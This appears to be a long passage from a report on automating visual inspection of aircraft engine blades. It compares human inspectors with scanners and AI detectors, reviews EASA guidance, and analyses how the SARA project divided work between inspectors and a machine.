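Aust and Pons compared people with machines on compressor blades from V2500 engines. Their 50 participants, all from one maintenance company, were 18 inspectors, 16 engineers and 16 assembly workers. The blades included many flaws close to the limit, which people often miss, so the figures don't represent everyday work.

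| Task | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 118 photographs of blades | 76.2% | 48.8% (software that compares the blade's outline with an undamaged one) |
| 20 borescope images | 63.8% | 47.4% (a commercial AI prototype) |
| 26 blades held in the hand | 84.0% | 100% (a 3D scanner) |

Only the borescope software, a prototype, had learned from examples. The outline software followed rules its developers wrote to find damage on the blade's edges, and it often missed dents on the blade's surface. Specifications often have omissions like this. The prototype had gaps too. It missed every bent blade, sometimes marked harmless deposits as flaws, and did badly on poorly lit blades. The outline software's failures were easy to explain from its design, but Aust and Pons could not say why the prototype, which came from outside the project, marked a deposit and missed a similar-looking flaw.

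The prototype took about 25 milliseconds per image, against 21 seconds for people, and made half as many false calls. The test used only still images, whereas in use the prototype would process video and have several chances to detect each flaw. The prototype is also at least four years old, so its score is a poor guide to current products.

The scanner got its perfect score without learning from examples. It measures the blade's shape and compares it with a reference, so it substitutes for an inspector's touch. It took about 55 seconds per blade, excluding setup, against 22 seconds for a person. It cannot reach blades inside an assembled engine, and Aust and Pons did not test it on dirty ones. People scored higher with blades in their hands than with photographs, which suggests that touch helps, but the two tasks used different sets of blades.

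Aust and Pons also noticed that participants tended to do better on the more dangerous types of flaw. They suspected that participants looked harder for the flaws that matter most, while the software relied on appearance alone.

Ünal and colleagues describe such a system in daily use at the hood factory. A robot arm carries the camera over each hood, the software flags suspicious areas, and an operator looks at them and decides. The time per hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, the station went from three operators to one, and the remaining operator reported less mental strain. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the product 82% less often.

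Ünal and colleagues accept the detector's 85% accuracy because an operator checks every flagged area. That check removes false calls but cannot catch a flaw the software never flagged, and an operator who looks at the hood 82% less often has fewer chances to notice one. The project's performance indicators cover workload, job satisfaction, efficiency and time, so they would not show a rise in faulty hoods leaving the station. A missed scratch on a kitchen hood does little harm, but the same arrangement would be harder to defend for engine blades.

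In *VISTA*, Mosca, Renò and colleagues (2024) describe an aircraft-cabin system that also has inspectors validate the defects it reports. Its robot photographs the surfaces of wall panels and measures the gaps and steps between them. The designers left judgements about comfort and appearance to people because they considered such judgements unsuitable for formal automatic rules.

Vision-language models, which take in text and images together, might reduce the problem of missing history, because a shop could give one the repair record and the manual along with the picture. Rice and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on their aircraft photographs without training it for the task. It found 53% of missing screws, 43% of cracks and 31% of open latches, compared with 81%, 90% and 96% for their purpose-built software. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are a poor guide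 to what such models can do now. The test also covered only finding flaws in photographs, and didn't try combining pictures with repair records, which would make these models most useful for sentencing.

### What European regulators ask

Anyone who wants to use a trained system in European aviation has to describe its job after all. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, lists questions for the early stages of an application. EASA (2026) suggests asking:

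- what task the system supports, what decisions it may influence, and what nobody should use it for
- within what operating conditions it is meant to work
- how the developers selected and labelled the data, and whether the data are representative
- whether the role given to people is realistic in normal and abnormal operations
- how the organisation will notice if performance declines or the incoming data change

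The question about people's role is unusually direct. EASA adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA also says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. When a detector highlights flaws for an inspector who looks only at what it flags, nobody has verified the zones it passed. On EASA's reasoning, the organisation is relying on the software for those zones and should qualify it.

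The latest final version of EASA's main guidance document, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI, dates from March 2024 and covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and took comments until 12 August. EASA is developing binding rules separately, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, linked to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

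EASA's framework asks developers to define an operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the whole system will work, and a matching set of conditions for the machine-learning part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives only limited guidance on deriving these definitions from assumptions about operations. The definitions can therefore reflect work-as-imagined. A developer who has never visited the shop could declare a steady temperature and clean blades, train on images that match, and pass every test. The thermal imaging room at Pratt & Whitney, with its sunlit windows and visitors cooling off, would have been outside the declared conditions on many summer afternoons.

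### What moves into the data

How far learning helps depends on which part of the inspector's work is in question.

| What the inspector relies on | Can a program learn it? | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| The look of a flaw, even if nobody can describe it | Yes | Enough labelled images, taken in conditions like the shop's |
| The feel of an edge | Through a substitute | A scan of the surface's shape |
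| Past and planned repairs | If the data include them | Somebody who knows that they matter and links the records to the images |
| Advice from polishers and colleagues | Rarely | Somebody who writes it down |
| Habits unrelated to the part, such as sparing a busy review board | Yes, although it shouldn't | Somebody who recognises those rulings and removes them |

Learning from examples closes the gap best in the first row, where interviews and manuals do worst. The gain is substantial because much of the tacit skill in visual search falls in that row.

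In the other rows, the gap moves into decisions about the data, such as what to record, whom to ask for labels, how to settle disagreements and when to collect new examples. People who don't do the inspecting often make these decisions, which then rest on work-as-imagined as much as a specification does. The decisions are also harder to check than a specification. An inspector who reads a rule about nicks can object that it ignores past peening, but no inspector is likely to look through 50,000 labelled images and notice that the peening counts are missing.

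Training data can nevertheless reveal a gap that a specification would hide. If inspectors ruled differently on two photographs that look almost the same, either somebody made a mistake or the inspectors used information that the photographs don't show. A developer can take both photographs back to the inspectors and ask what made the difference, but averaging the two labels would discard that clue.

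## Which human practices a machine should keep

Once a team knows how inspectors really work, it has to decide how much of that work a machine should reproduce. Work-as-done only describes what inspectors do and doesn't show that they should do it. People usually reply that experienced people know best, and researchers have been able to test that claim.

### How often inspectors miss flaws and disagree

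For its *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), the US Federal Aviation Administration had twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spend two days in an Albuquerque hangar, examining a Boeing 737 and test panels with known cracks. *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis* (2022) gives the details behind the 15.4% agreement rate among staff at an engine maintenance company.

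| People and date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 airline inspectors, 1996 | 117 cracks at rivets in test panels | Found 22 to 77 cracks, with 2 to 40 false calls at 382 sound places |
| 11 of the same inspectors | 98 metal clips inside the 737, 24 of them cracked | Found 12 to 21, with 1 to 12 false calls |
| 12 other inspectors and 12 other aviation workers, 1996 | The test panels, under different lighting | Inspectors found 50% of cracks, the others 45% |
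| 50 engine maintenance staff, 2022 | 26 blades, each judged twice | Right both times on 67.7% of blades, same ruling both times on 82.5% |

These were tests, so they are only a guide to how inspectors work on an ordinary shift. The airline inspectors also said they would have checked doubtful rivets with eddy current equipment, so many of their false calls would not have led to needless repairs.

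All 50 people agreed on 4 of the 26 blades (15.4%). Agreement depends heavily on the size of the group. Two people agreed on 65.4% of the blades and five people on 30.8%. The figure for two is a better guide to what happens when one inspector checks another's work.

Other techniques have similar problems. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, Drury and colleagues cite a detection rate of around 50% for penetrant inspection. They also report that engineers who design a product often write its inspection procedure on the false assumption that inspectors will catch everything. The written procedure is therefore no safer as a standard than what inspectors actually do. Both need checking against parts whose flaws are independently known.

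A designer can't choose which practices to keep by copying the best inspector, because the best inspector at one task may be poor at another. The person who found the fewest cracks in the FAA's panels (22 of 117) tied for finding the most flaws on the aircraft itself (34 of 64). See and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in airport baggage screening, where no test or group of tests has explained more than 4% of the variation in screeners' accuracy.

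The FAA's researchers also used video to separate cracks that inspectors never noticed from those they examined and dismissed. Inspectors noticed only 44% to 69% of the cracks. Three of them reported every crack they noticed, though one of the three also reported every crack-free rivet he stopped to examine. The weakest inspector dismissed more than half of the cracks he noticed. A designer therefore has little reason to copy how people search and more reason to study how the best inspectors decide.

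### Adjustments that lose flaws

On the 737, a crack had completely severed a frame. All 12 inspectors reported it, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches away. At least one stopped looking there because the whole frame would need splicing, saying "There's no sense in looking around here any more". Stopping is reasonable if the repair replaces the damaged area, but the inspector may be wrong about that, and a mechanic may repair only what the report lists. A machine could stop at the first serious flaw in a blade that will be scrapped, but it should keep inspecting one that will be repaired.

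Another inspector had found a way to inspect without bending over, which kept his eyes farther from the surface. He was the worst at finding cracks on the aircraft, and the researchers attributed this partly to the distance.

Some habits exist because the tools are bad. Several inspectors read the job card, the sheet that sets out the task, and then laid it aside. One of them said he had finished, saw that a monitor did not believe him, went back, and found that he had skipped part of the area. He then reported three more flaws. But some of the cards showed parts from an angle that nobody can see on an assembled aircraft, so inspectors had a reason to ignore them. Better pictures would be a safer fix than a machine that also disregarded the card.

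Inspectors rarely learn that a habit is unsafe. Suppose a habit causes one missed flaw per 10,000 blades, and an inspector handles 3,000 blades a year. The inspector will miss a flaw this way about once every three years, and will probably never hear about it. Years without a complaint are therefore weak evidence that a habit is safe.

### Safeguards that no document lists

The FAA's job cards also show why removing an inspector's adjustment can be dangerous. Each card defined the inspection area as the space between two numbered positions on the fuselage, each marked by a frame. Some inspectors stopped at the near face of the boundary frame, while others examined all of it. If two neighbouring jobs both leave out the shared frame, nobody inspects it. Inspectors often avoided this by looking a little beyond the boundary, although several said supervisors had questioned them for reporting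 flaws there. A robot that inspected only the stated area would lose this overlap, but its records would still show complete coverage.

Inspectors also knew where this model of aircraft tends to crack. Nine found a pair of cracks that most of them called a chronic problem, and some said their own facility had written a job card for it, turning its inspectors' knowledge into a procedure.

Knowing the problem areas can narrow an inspector's attention. One inspector fetched a magnifying glass to look for a crack he was sure existed, and missed a 1.5-inch crack three inches above the spot. The researchers concluded that this knowledge helps more than it harms. A machine could keep the benefit by using a list of those areas, and still scan the rest evenly.

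### Whether success and failure have the same source

Hollnagel's theory gives the strongest general reason to protect adjustments. No specification matches working conditions completely, so people have to adjust, and their adjustments are approximate because time, staff and information are limited (Hollnagel, 2010). This variability usually leads to success and sometimes to failure, so a manager who suppresses it to prevent failures will also lose successes.

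In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) propose Safety-II, an approach that tries to make as many things as possible go right, whereas the traditional approach, which they call Safety-I, tries to make as few things as possible go wrong. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Hollnagel criticises the supposedly obvious solution of replacing unreliable people with automation.

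Critics dispute both Hollnagel's history of safety engineering and his advice. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, argues that he misdescribes the field. A restatement of her argument, *Safety III* (2026), denies that Safety-I, meaning a focus on analysing accidents afterwards, was ever the prevailing approach in any industry. Engineers have mostly tried to prevent accidents before they happen.

*The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) attacks resilience engineering, the school behind Safety-II. It quotes a description of the school as concerned with working "as close as possible to the boundaries of failure", and contrasts this with defences in depth, which puts several barriers between a fault and an accident. In inspection, a tolerance limit usually includes a margin for things nobody can measure. An inspector who accepts a flaw slightly over the limit, because the limit is known to be cautious,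 uses up some of that margin. But the quoted description is not Hollnagel's, and he wants to keep variability within acceptable limits.

The more useful criticism is that his claim doesn't tell a designer which adjustments to keep. Looking beyond the boundary frame and stopping after the first big crack are both adjustments, but the first predictably makes a missed flaw less likely and the second makes it more likely. Researchers can also link kinds of variation to results. In the FAA's test, inspectors who spent more time on all their jobs combined tended to find more of the cracked clips (rank correlation 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match). This evidence is only suggestive because there were 11 inspectors, and time spent on the clip job itself was a much weaker predictor.

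Adjustment in general may therefore lead to both success and failure, but particular adjustments clearly tend toward one or the other, so a designer has to examine each one.

### A test for any practice

Four questions bring the two sides of this argument together:

1. What demand does the practice meet? It may be a property of the part, a gap in the manual, a bad tool or pressure from the schedule. If nobody can name a demand, someone should watch the practice before dropping it, because inspectors can't always explain what they do.
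2. Does the demand survive automation? If it disappears with the old tool, the practice can go too.
3. Is there a safer way to meet it? If there is, the team should build that instead of copying the practice.
4. Who is accountable? A named person or organisation has to answer for the result, including when a machine does the work.

A practice can also respond to a real pressure that should not affect the inspection decision. If inspectors avoid referring parts because the review board is overloaded, it is safer to give the board more staff.

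The answers differ for four practices from the Montréal repair shop.

| Practice | Demand | Does it survive? | Safer way | Who should be accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanding away light marks | Clear harmless or doubtful marks without using up a polishing | Yes | An approved, recorded light repair | Whoever approves the repair method, and the person who does it |
| Averaging readings from a worn gauge | Get a depth that can be trusted | Only as scanner error | A checked instrument with a known error | Whoever maintains and checks the instrument |
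| Asking a polisher | Learn whether the metal can take the repair | Yes | The same conversation, with thickness data and a record | The person who prescribes the repair |
| Skipping classification when limits are equal | Avoid work that can't change the ruling | Partly | Record the type if known, but don't wait for it | Whoever keeps the limits up to date |

Sanding should be kept, but as an official step rather than a private habit. Parts will still have scratches, and a scanner may report more of them than an inspector would. In *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, the 3D scanner picked up even very small deviations in shape. An approved procedure could specify the zones where light sanding is safe, require a crack check first, and require a record of the mark before and after. SARA's French name refers to automated repair as well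 as analysis, so a machine might eventually do the sanding itself. It would need the same restrictions, because a robot that sanded over one crack would consistently sand over similar ones.

Averaging readings is the clearest example of a habit the machine should not copy. The shop's inspectors are supposed to measure a flaw at its deepest point, but in practice they average their readings. Suppose the limit is 0.12 mm and three readings give 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13 mm. The average is about 0.113 mm, so the inspector accepts the flaw, although one reading suggests that it is too deep. It would be safer to use the deepest credible reading or refer the part.

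Better instruments meet this demand more directly. Aust and Donskoy (2025) describe manual measurement in which inspectors make a cast of the flaw and view its profile on a projector. Results vary with the operator, so Aust and Donskoy propose a handheld 3D scanner instead. The scanner's own error would still matter when a measurement is close to a limit.

The inspector's conversation with the polisher should stay, because polishers will know things the manual leaves out for as long as people do the polishing. The machine can help by showing the metal's thickness, but it could also prescribe a repair before anyone can ask the polisher. A design that keeps the practice would let the inspector delay a doubtful repair until the polisher answers, and would store the answer so others can check it. The polisher's advice can be wrong, so it shouldn't override the minimum thickness.

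Skipping classification is the only one of the four practices that software should copy in roughly its present form. Software can classify a flaw almost instantly, so the time saving matters less than it did. But if a mark might be a nick or a dent, and the limit is the same for both, uncertainty about the type shouldn't send the blade to an inspector. The shortcut applies only when every type the mark could plausibly be has the same limit, so it doesn't apply if the mark might also be a crack. The software should look up the current limits each time, because a revised manual could make them differ. It should still record a type when it can, since engineers use types to trace damage that happens in the shop.

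### Practices that break a rule and work

Inspectors sometimes break a rule for a good reason. In Montréal, for example, they assign a flaw to a repair that the shop doesn't normally use for it, after checking with the repair operators that this is safe. If the shop tolerates the practice but never writes it down, a machine built from the manual will order an extra repair, and one trained on past rulings may copy the exception without checking with the operators first.

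In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues contrast two ways to manage safety that would treat such a case differently. Under centralised control, the organisation decides what is safe and gets people to comply, while under guided adaptability it helps them adapt safely. A repair shop needs some of both, because inspectors are the first to meet a case the manual doesn't fit, but they can't calculate how an unusual repair affects a blade's strength.

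The Montréal shop already has a way to connect the two. Cabour shows that when the review board deals with a part the documents don't cover, its work can lead to a new local procedure. The shop could also send recurring exceptions to the board, even when no single part needs a referral. Inspectors would submit a set of cases, engineers would test whether the unusual repair works, and the board would approve it with conditions or ban it and explain why. Until the board decides, the software should leave that choice to a person. The board would need time for this, and if it is already overloaded, inspectors will go on settling cases among themselves.

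Regulators can help by allowing conditional trials. The US rail waiver allowed fewer track patrols, but the old patrols return if defects exceed set thresholds. A similar permission for light sanding could cover one type of part for a fixed period and require a second inspection of every sanded area. This would produce evidence that an unrecorded habit or a flat ban cannot.

Companies also have to look beyond the person who broke the rule. Research for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, traced errors in examinations of this kind to organisational, group, environmental, task and individual factors. Its remedies include better scheduling, information and data review. If inspectors skip a step whenever a shift is short of time, retraining them won't fix the shortage, and a machine that performs the step will help only if the schedule leaves someone time to deal with what it finds.

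## Methods that bring the real work into design

A team cannot decide whether to keep a practice it does not know about. Sanding a blade during inspection appears in no manual, and inspectors are unlikely to mention it when asked through their employer. Ergonomists and psychologists have developed several methods for uncovering such work. The methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts looking.

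### Five ways to study a job

Ergonomic work analysis is the field method of the French-speaking tradition. *Work analysis* traces it to France, Belgium and Denmark, where ergonomists avoided the name "task analysis" because "task" has different connotations in English. The analyst watches people at work, asks them what happened, and looks for the conditions that led to each action, such as rules, tools, deadlines and colleagues. In the Montréal shop, this method connects an inspector's use of sandpaper to the limit on official polishings.

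Cognitive task analysis focuses on how an expert thinks. It owes much to the psychologist Gary Klein and others who studied how experienced people make decisions on the job. The analyst has an expert think aloud or go back over a difficult case, and notes which signs the expert noticed and which options the expert rejected. This is a good way to learn how an inspector tells a nick from a dent, but used alone it may miss help the inspector got from other workers, such as a polisher.

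Cognitive work analysis, developed by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and set out in a 1999 book by Kim Vicente, starts from the limits that any worker or machine must respect. On a fan blade, these include the thickness of the remaining metal and the number of repairs still allowed. Its five parts cover the purposes and physical means of the work, the decisions it requires, the possible strategies for each decision, the ways people and machines could share the work, and the skills they would need. The method does not depend on how people do the job today, so it suits jobs that do not exist yet. But it is long and abstract, and many projects complete only the first part or two.

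Work-centred design covers a whole project, from field study to evaluation. Robert Eggleston, who worked for the US Air Force's research laboratory, and the cognitive engineer Emilie Roth did much to develop it. Designers describe what the work requires without specifying how to do it. For example, an inspector may need to find out how many repairs an area can still take, and reading an engraved mark is only one way to do so. Designers then judge the finished system by how well it helps people meet those requirements, as well as by whether each feature works.

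Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method is used to study how ordinary variations in work combine. The analyst lists the functions in everyday work and describes each by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The analyst then asks how each output normally varies and whether several variations could reinforce one another. For example, a blade's repair record may arrive late when the depth gauge is worn and the review board has a backlog. The shop can cope with any one of these problems, but when all three occur together, an inspector may rule on a borderline flaw without its history or a reliable depth measurement, and the backlog is a reason not to refer it to the board.

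| Method | What it is best at finding | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ergonomic work analysis | Adjustments, and the conditions that cause them | Long periods on site, and results that designers find hard to use |
| Cognitive task analysis | The signs and reasoning experts rely on | Experts' time, and a narrow view of colleagues and organisation |
| Cognitive work analysis | Limits that will still apply after the job changes | Specialist training and a great deal of analysis |
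| Work-centred design | Whether a system supports the job as a whole | A commitment that must start before anyone chooses the technology |
| Functional resonance analysis | Combinations of harmless variations that cause trouble | No probabilities, and diagrams that quickly become crowded |

The entries on cost are rough because no study seems to have applied all five methods to the same inspection job. The SARA researchers combined the first two methods with knowledge engineering, which puts expert knowledge into a form a computer can use.

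### From the procedures to the engineers' questions

In Montréal, the researchers read the procedures first because an observer who doesn't know what a procedure requires cannot recognise what inspectors add to it. They then watched in silence before asking inspectors to think aloud, since people may search differently while explaining what they are doing.

For every event in their log, the researchers filled in the task it belonged to, its goal and the thinking behind it. They turned blank or doubtful entries into questions for the next interview, which was based on notes or recordings. A recording helps because the inspector can explain what happened without having to remember it.

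Cabour and colleagues then sorted the material into themes, including constraints, messages between workers, signs that drew an inspector's attention, and differences from the procedure. They returned to the shop floor when something was unclear. They stopped when new sessions repeated what they already knew, and they acknowledge that deciding when to stop was a matter of their own judgement.

The interviews with the engineers established what they needed and at which stage of the project. About half of the relevant knowledge concerned diagnosing flaws. The timing mattered because a list of the signs of a nick is most useful to someone still choosing what the software should measure.

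### The four models

The activity model represents the whole inspection as a branching sequence. For each decision, it lists the rules that apply, the knowledge the inspector uses and the possible next steps, including ways to work around a limitation in the procedure. The researchers wrote the branches with words such as IF, AND and THEN so that a programmer could easily turn them into code.

The defect characterisation model is the chart of 16 types of flaw, with the signs that separate types that resemble each other.

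The repair decision tree follows the inspector's reasoning, from finding, locating and classifying a flaw to choosing a repair and fitting it into the repair plan.

The information flow model traces who needs which facts, where they get them and in what format. For example, the name of an area is text, a depth is a decimal number and a count of past repairs is a whole number. A database designer has to settle all of these details, even those that sound trivial.

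Some of this describes the job as it is, and some specifies what a system should do. These are easy to confuse. For example, an arrow from polisher to inspector shows that the two talk, but an engineer could misread it as a requirement for a data link.

### A list of 120 functions

The engineers still could not tell from the models how much of the job SARA could do. To find out, the researchers broke the inspectors' work into 120 functions that a fully automatic system would have to perform. Six people, mostly automation engineers and team leaders, sorted the functions by whether the machine could perform them alone, only with a person's help, or not at all.

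Technological coverage is the share of functions in the first two groups:

coverage = 100 × (functions the machine performs alone + functions it shares with a person) ÷ all functions

For SARA this gives 100 × (31 + 23) ÷ 120, or 45%. Cabour breaks the count down by stage, and the last column below applies the formula to each stage.

| Stage | Functions | Machine alone | Shared | Person alone | Not applicable | Coverage |
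|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 18 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 17% |
| Search | 31 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 74% |
| Diagnosis | 51 | 12 | 10 | 28 | 1 | 43% |
| Carrying out the decision | 17 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 35% |
| Completion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 120 | 31 | 23 | 61 | 5 | 45% |

The thesis gives 42% for the search, counting only the functions the machine performs alone. Including shared functions, as the overall 45% does, raises the search figure to 74%. Both figures fall short of the original plan to automate the search completely. The team expected people to keep 41 of the 61 functions in the "person alone" column permanently and the other 20 for the time being. Counting shared functions, inspectors would take part in 84 of the 120 functions, or 70%.

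A second count covered the 37 variables that inspectors consider when they decide on a flaw. SARA would handle seven fully and five partly, and seven would stop being relevant. It could not handle the other 18, including every limit on repeating a repair.

Coverage is a forecast, because the engineers judged what the planned machine would be able to do and did not test it. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. If the team had listed "scan the part" as ten functions, one for each area, coverage would have risen to 63 out of 129, or 49%, with the same machine. The list also leaves out functions that the development plan had already excluded, so the machine's share of the whole job is probably lower than 45%.

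Some ratings changed between 2021 and 2023. In *Extending System Performance Past the Boundaries of Technical Maturity* (2021), SARA works out how many repairs each area may still have, whereas the 2023 thesis gives that function to people. In 2021 the researchers also called it essential to check whether a planned repair would remove a flaw, but the thesis lists this check as no longer relevant, without explaining the change. Engineers learn more as they build, but these changes are a reason to treat 45% as approximate.

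Cabour suggests that the result should also lower estimates of how many jobs machines could take over. Those estimates had already fallen from 47% of occupations to 9% of jobs when researchers looked at tasks instead of whole occupations. But coverage is the share of one job that one planned machine could perform, so it can't be compared with a share of jobs in an economy, and a study of one job can't be used to correct an economy-wide estimate.

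The more useful result is the list itself. It gave engineers and researchers a common set of items to argue about.

### Who needs whom for an engraved mark

The researchers used interdependence analysis to work out how a person and a machine would carry out a function they share, which a list of functions does not explain. The method, developed by the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson and his colleagues, starts from the observation that giving a function to one party usually creates work for the other.

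The researchers grouped the 120 functions into 24 tasks and 56 sub-tasks. For each sub-task they considered two arrangements, one in which the machine does the work and the inspector supports it, and one in which they swap roles. Colours show whether the performer could do the sub-task alone, do it but not reliably, do only part of it, or not do it at all. The supporter gets a similar rating. The analyst then traces a path through the machine's cameras, rules, database and screen, and through the inspector's perception, reasoning and actions. If the path breaks, the machine needs further development, the inspector needs training, or the designers need to choose the other arrangement.

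The marks that workers engrave on a blade after a repair make a good example. An inspector who uses them has to:

1. find out which repairs the blade has had
2. find the polishing marks they left
3. match each mark to a type of repair
4. look up how many times the shop may apply that repair
5. subtract the number already done
6. decide whether another is possible

SARA could see some of the old polishing marks with its cameras, and engineers could program the limits into it. But it could not read engraved characters or connect to the shop's records, so it could not tell which repairs had been done or how often. In the arrangement where the machine does the work, the inspector would therefore enter which repairs had been done and how many, and mark the area on a computer drawing of the part. SARA would then display how many more repairs were allowed, and the inspector would confirm the number.

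The inspector still does most of the difficult work in this arrangement, and the machine only does a subtraction. Typing in the count also introduces a new kind of mistake. If a blade has had six of its seven permitted peenings and the inspector enters five, the screen will show two remaining instead of one. An inspector who trusts the screen could then approve one peening too many. The designer of the confirmation step would have to make the inspector look at the blade again, not just at the screen.

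The researchers found that this arrangement would need further development to work, even with the inspector's help. The alternative was to leave the function with the inspector, who can do all of it but may overlook faint polishing marks. It might be sensible to use the cameras to flag possible old repairs, the one part of the function where people are unreliable, and leave the reading and counting to the inspector.

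### Eight cases the plan did not cover

The interdependence analysis produced eight cases in which the planned system might fail. Five engineers and researchers discussed them in a meeting of about 75 minutes and found that the system could already handle one of the cases.

| Case | What the planned system did | Decision for the time being | Possible later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the part | Could not retrieve it | Inspector enters and checks it, and can override the ruling | Retrieve it from a local file or the shop's system |
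| Version of the manual that applies to the customer's order | Used the latest version | None found | Connect to the shop's database and let inspectors change the version |
| Whether a repair is approved for this part number | Did not check | Inspector checks before loading the part | Automatic matching, as a low priority |
| Finding every type of flaw | Missed some | Inspector rechecks the weak areas | Add a ring-shaped light |
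| Telling similar flaws apart | Could not do so reliably | Inspector reviews the report and classifies if necessary | Add an alert and a way to correct the type, or ask the manufacturer to drop the distinction |
| Flaw in an area where none is allowed | Did not point it out | Inspector checks the report | Program it to do so |
| Flaw across two areas | Applied the stricter limit | No change needed | None |
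| Units of measurement | Showed millimetres and pixels | Show millimetres and inches | None |

The designers had thought carefully about the case they had covered, a flaw that crossed a boundary. SARA applied the stricter limit to such a flaw, and as a precaution its map of the blade showed the critical areas as slightly larger than they are.

The most worrying case is the version of the manual. A customer's order can require an older version, so a system that always loads the latest one may compare a correctly measured flaw with the wrong limit. Nothing on the screen would look unusual, and the people at the meeting found no temporary remedy.

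One suggestion was to ask the manufacturer to stop distinguishing between two similar types of flaw, which would mean changing the rule to suit the machine. The manufacturer could do this safely by applying the stricter limit to both types, but the shop would then repair or reject dents that it now accepts.

Comparing the software's sequence with the inspectors' showed another possible weakness. SARA first estimated a flaw's size from ordinary images, and it measured the depth precisely with the 3D cameras only if the flaw failed this check. The second measurement can therefore prevent a good blade from being rejected, but it can't catch a deep flaw that the first estimate wrongly passed.

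### What the engineers did with the models

The most direct evidence of the models' value is the engineers' use of them. In *Aligning work analysis and modeling with the engineering goals*, Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2022) separate the contributions they could demonstrate from those they only expected.

The database team used the information flow model to decide what to store for each kind of worker. It learned from the same fieldwork that somebody would have to enter the engraved repair marks by hand. The software team found rules in the activity model and the decision tree that its decision programs lacked, and added them. It also used the models to decide which functions were worth automating. The comparison between the job and the planned functions was a reason for the client to give up on a machine that would work without inspectors.

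The software team now had rules that captured the inspectors' reasoning about repairs, but SARA had no access to the repair records needed to apply them. The function list still leaves the choice of repair to a person.

The vision researchers described a mark by properties such as its deepest point and the number of points it covered in a 3D image. After seeing the chart of flaws, they thought of measuring its contour as well. This was easy to try because a colleague already had what was needed to look at the edges.

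The idea does not seem to have reached the working system by the time of the thesis. The thesis's diagram of SARA's software still puts nicks and dents into a single family, "NickDent", and inspectors could not correct the type on the screen. Cabour expected this to lead to wrong rulings where nicks and dents have different limits. There is no evidence that the chart improved SARA's classification.

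### What became of SARA

SARA began with larger ambitions. Aéro Montréal (2018), a Quebec aerospace industry association, announced nearly 4.3 million Canadian dollars in provincial funding for a project to build a machine that would automatically inspect and repair critical engine parts. The robotics company AV&R led the project, and its partners included Rolls-Royce, Canada's National Research Council, Laval University and Polytechnique Montréal. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research placements in companies, describes the aim as automating inspection, sentencing and the removal of flaws, and preparing the result for production. AV&R hoped to sell the system to other Rolls-Royce sites, and in an interview with Aero-Mag it called the work one of its major research projects.

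By February 2023 SARA was a prototype. Cabour's research covered levels 3 to 5 of the nine-level scale engineers use to rate the readiness of new technology, on which level 9 means proven in use. The lockout had prevented the trials with inspectors, and the thesis recommended holding them once it ended.

There appears to be no published account since then of those trials or of SARA in regular service. AirInsight (2025) describes AV&R as a supplier of vision systems and robots for making new engine components. New parts are an easier market in one respect, because they have no earlier repairs to look up. This evidence doesn't prove that the partners abandoned SARA, since companies do not always announce what they install or drop. The labour dispute, the cost or a change in Rolls-Royce's priorities could each explain the lack of reports as well as a technical weakness could.

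Cabour suggested how the shop might use the machine as it stood. Inspectors could go on inspecting by hand and scan only flaws whose depth they could not judge, or only areas with very strict limits. This would reduce the work of the laboratory that now measures doubtful flaws. It would also limit the time inspectors spent fixing parts into the holder that SARA required, a task Cabour expected to be tedious enough to discourage them from scanning every part. A 45% machine may be most useful for a small share of well-chosen cases.

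### Whether such methods pay

A fair test of field study would compare two systems built for the same job, one with field study and one without. As far as can be established, nobody has published such a test for inspection machines. In SARA's cancelled trials, inspectors were to use the system on realistic cases, think aloud and rate on a nine-point scale how well it supported each part of their work. The results would have shown how well SARA helped them, but not how well it would have done without the fieldwork.

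The closest controlled evidence concerns displays. Ecological interface design uses ideas from cognitive work analysis to show operators the limits and relationships that govern a plant, as well as individual readings. Vicente reviewed the experiments in 2002 and concluded that such displays improved performance on problem-solving tasks compared with the usual industry designs of the time. However, Vicente helped to invent the approach, and many of the experiments used simulated plants. The evidence supports the claim that studying a job's limits can lead to a better screen, but it doesn't show that field study produces a better division of work between an inspector and a scanner.

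SARA offers evidence that fieldwork changed design decisions. After the fieldwork, the team dropped its plan for a machine that would work alone and planned one that would need inspectors throughout. Engineers also changed code, database plans and units of measurement. Most of this account comes from the researchers whose methods were being tested, but the changes are specific enough to be credible.

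Field study probably adds most where the machine's mistakes would go unnoticed. Any competent trial would probably have turned up some of these problems, since an inspector who saw a depth in pixels would have complained within minutes. But when the machine uses the wrong version of the manual or fails to count a repair, the output looks normal, and a tester who doesn't know the blade's history has no reason to object.

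Cabour and his co-authors most readily accept the objection that their method takes too long. They write that it suits short projects poorly because collecting and checking the data took so much time. Their sessions with workers totalled about 58 hours but were spread over 16 months, and reading, analysis and modelling took further time. They suggest group interviews as a way to reach agreement faster. A team with less time could also study only the decision stage, where most of the undocumented work was, but this would assume that the pattern found in Montréal holds elsewhere.

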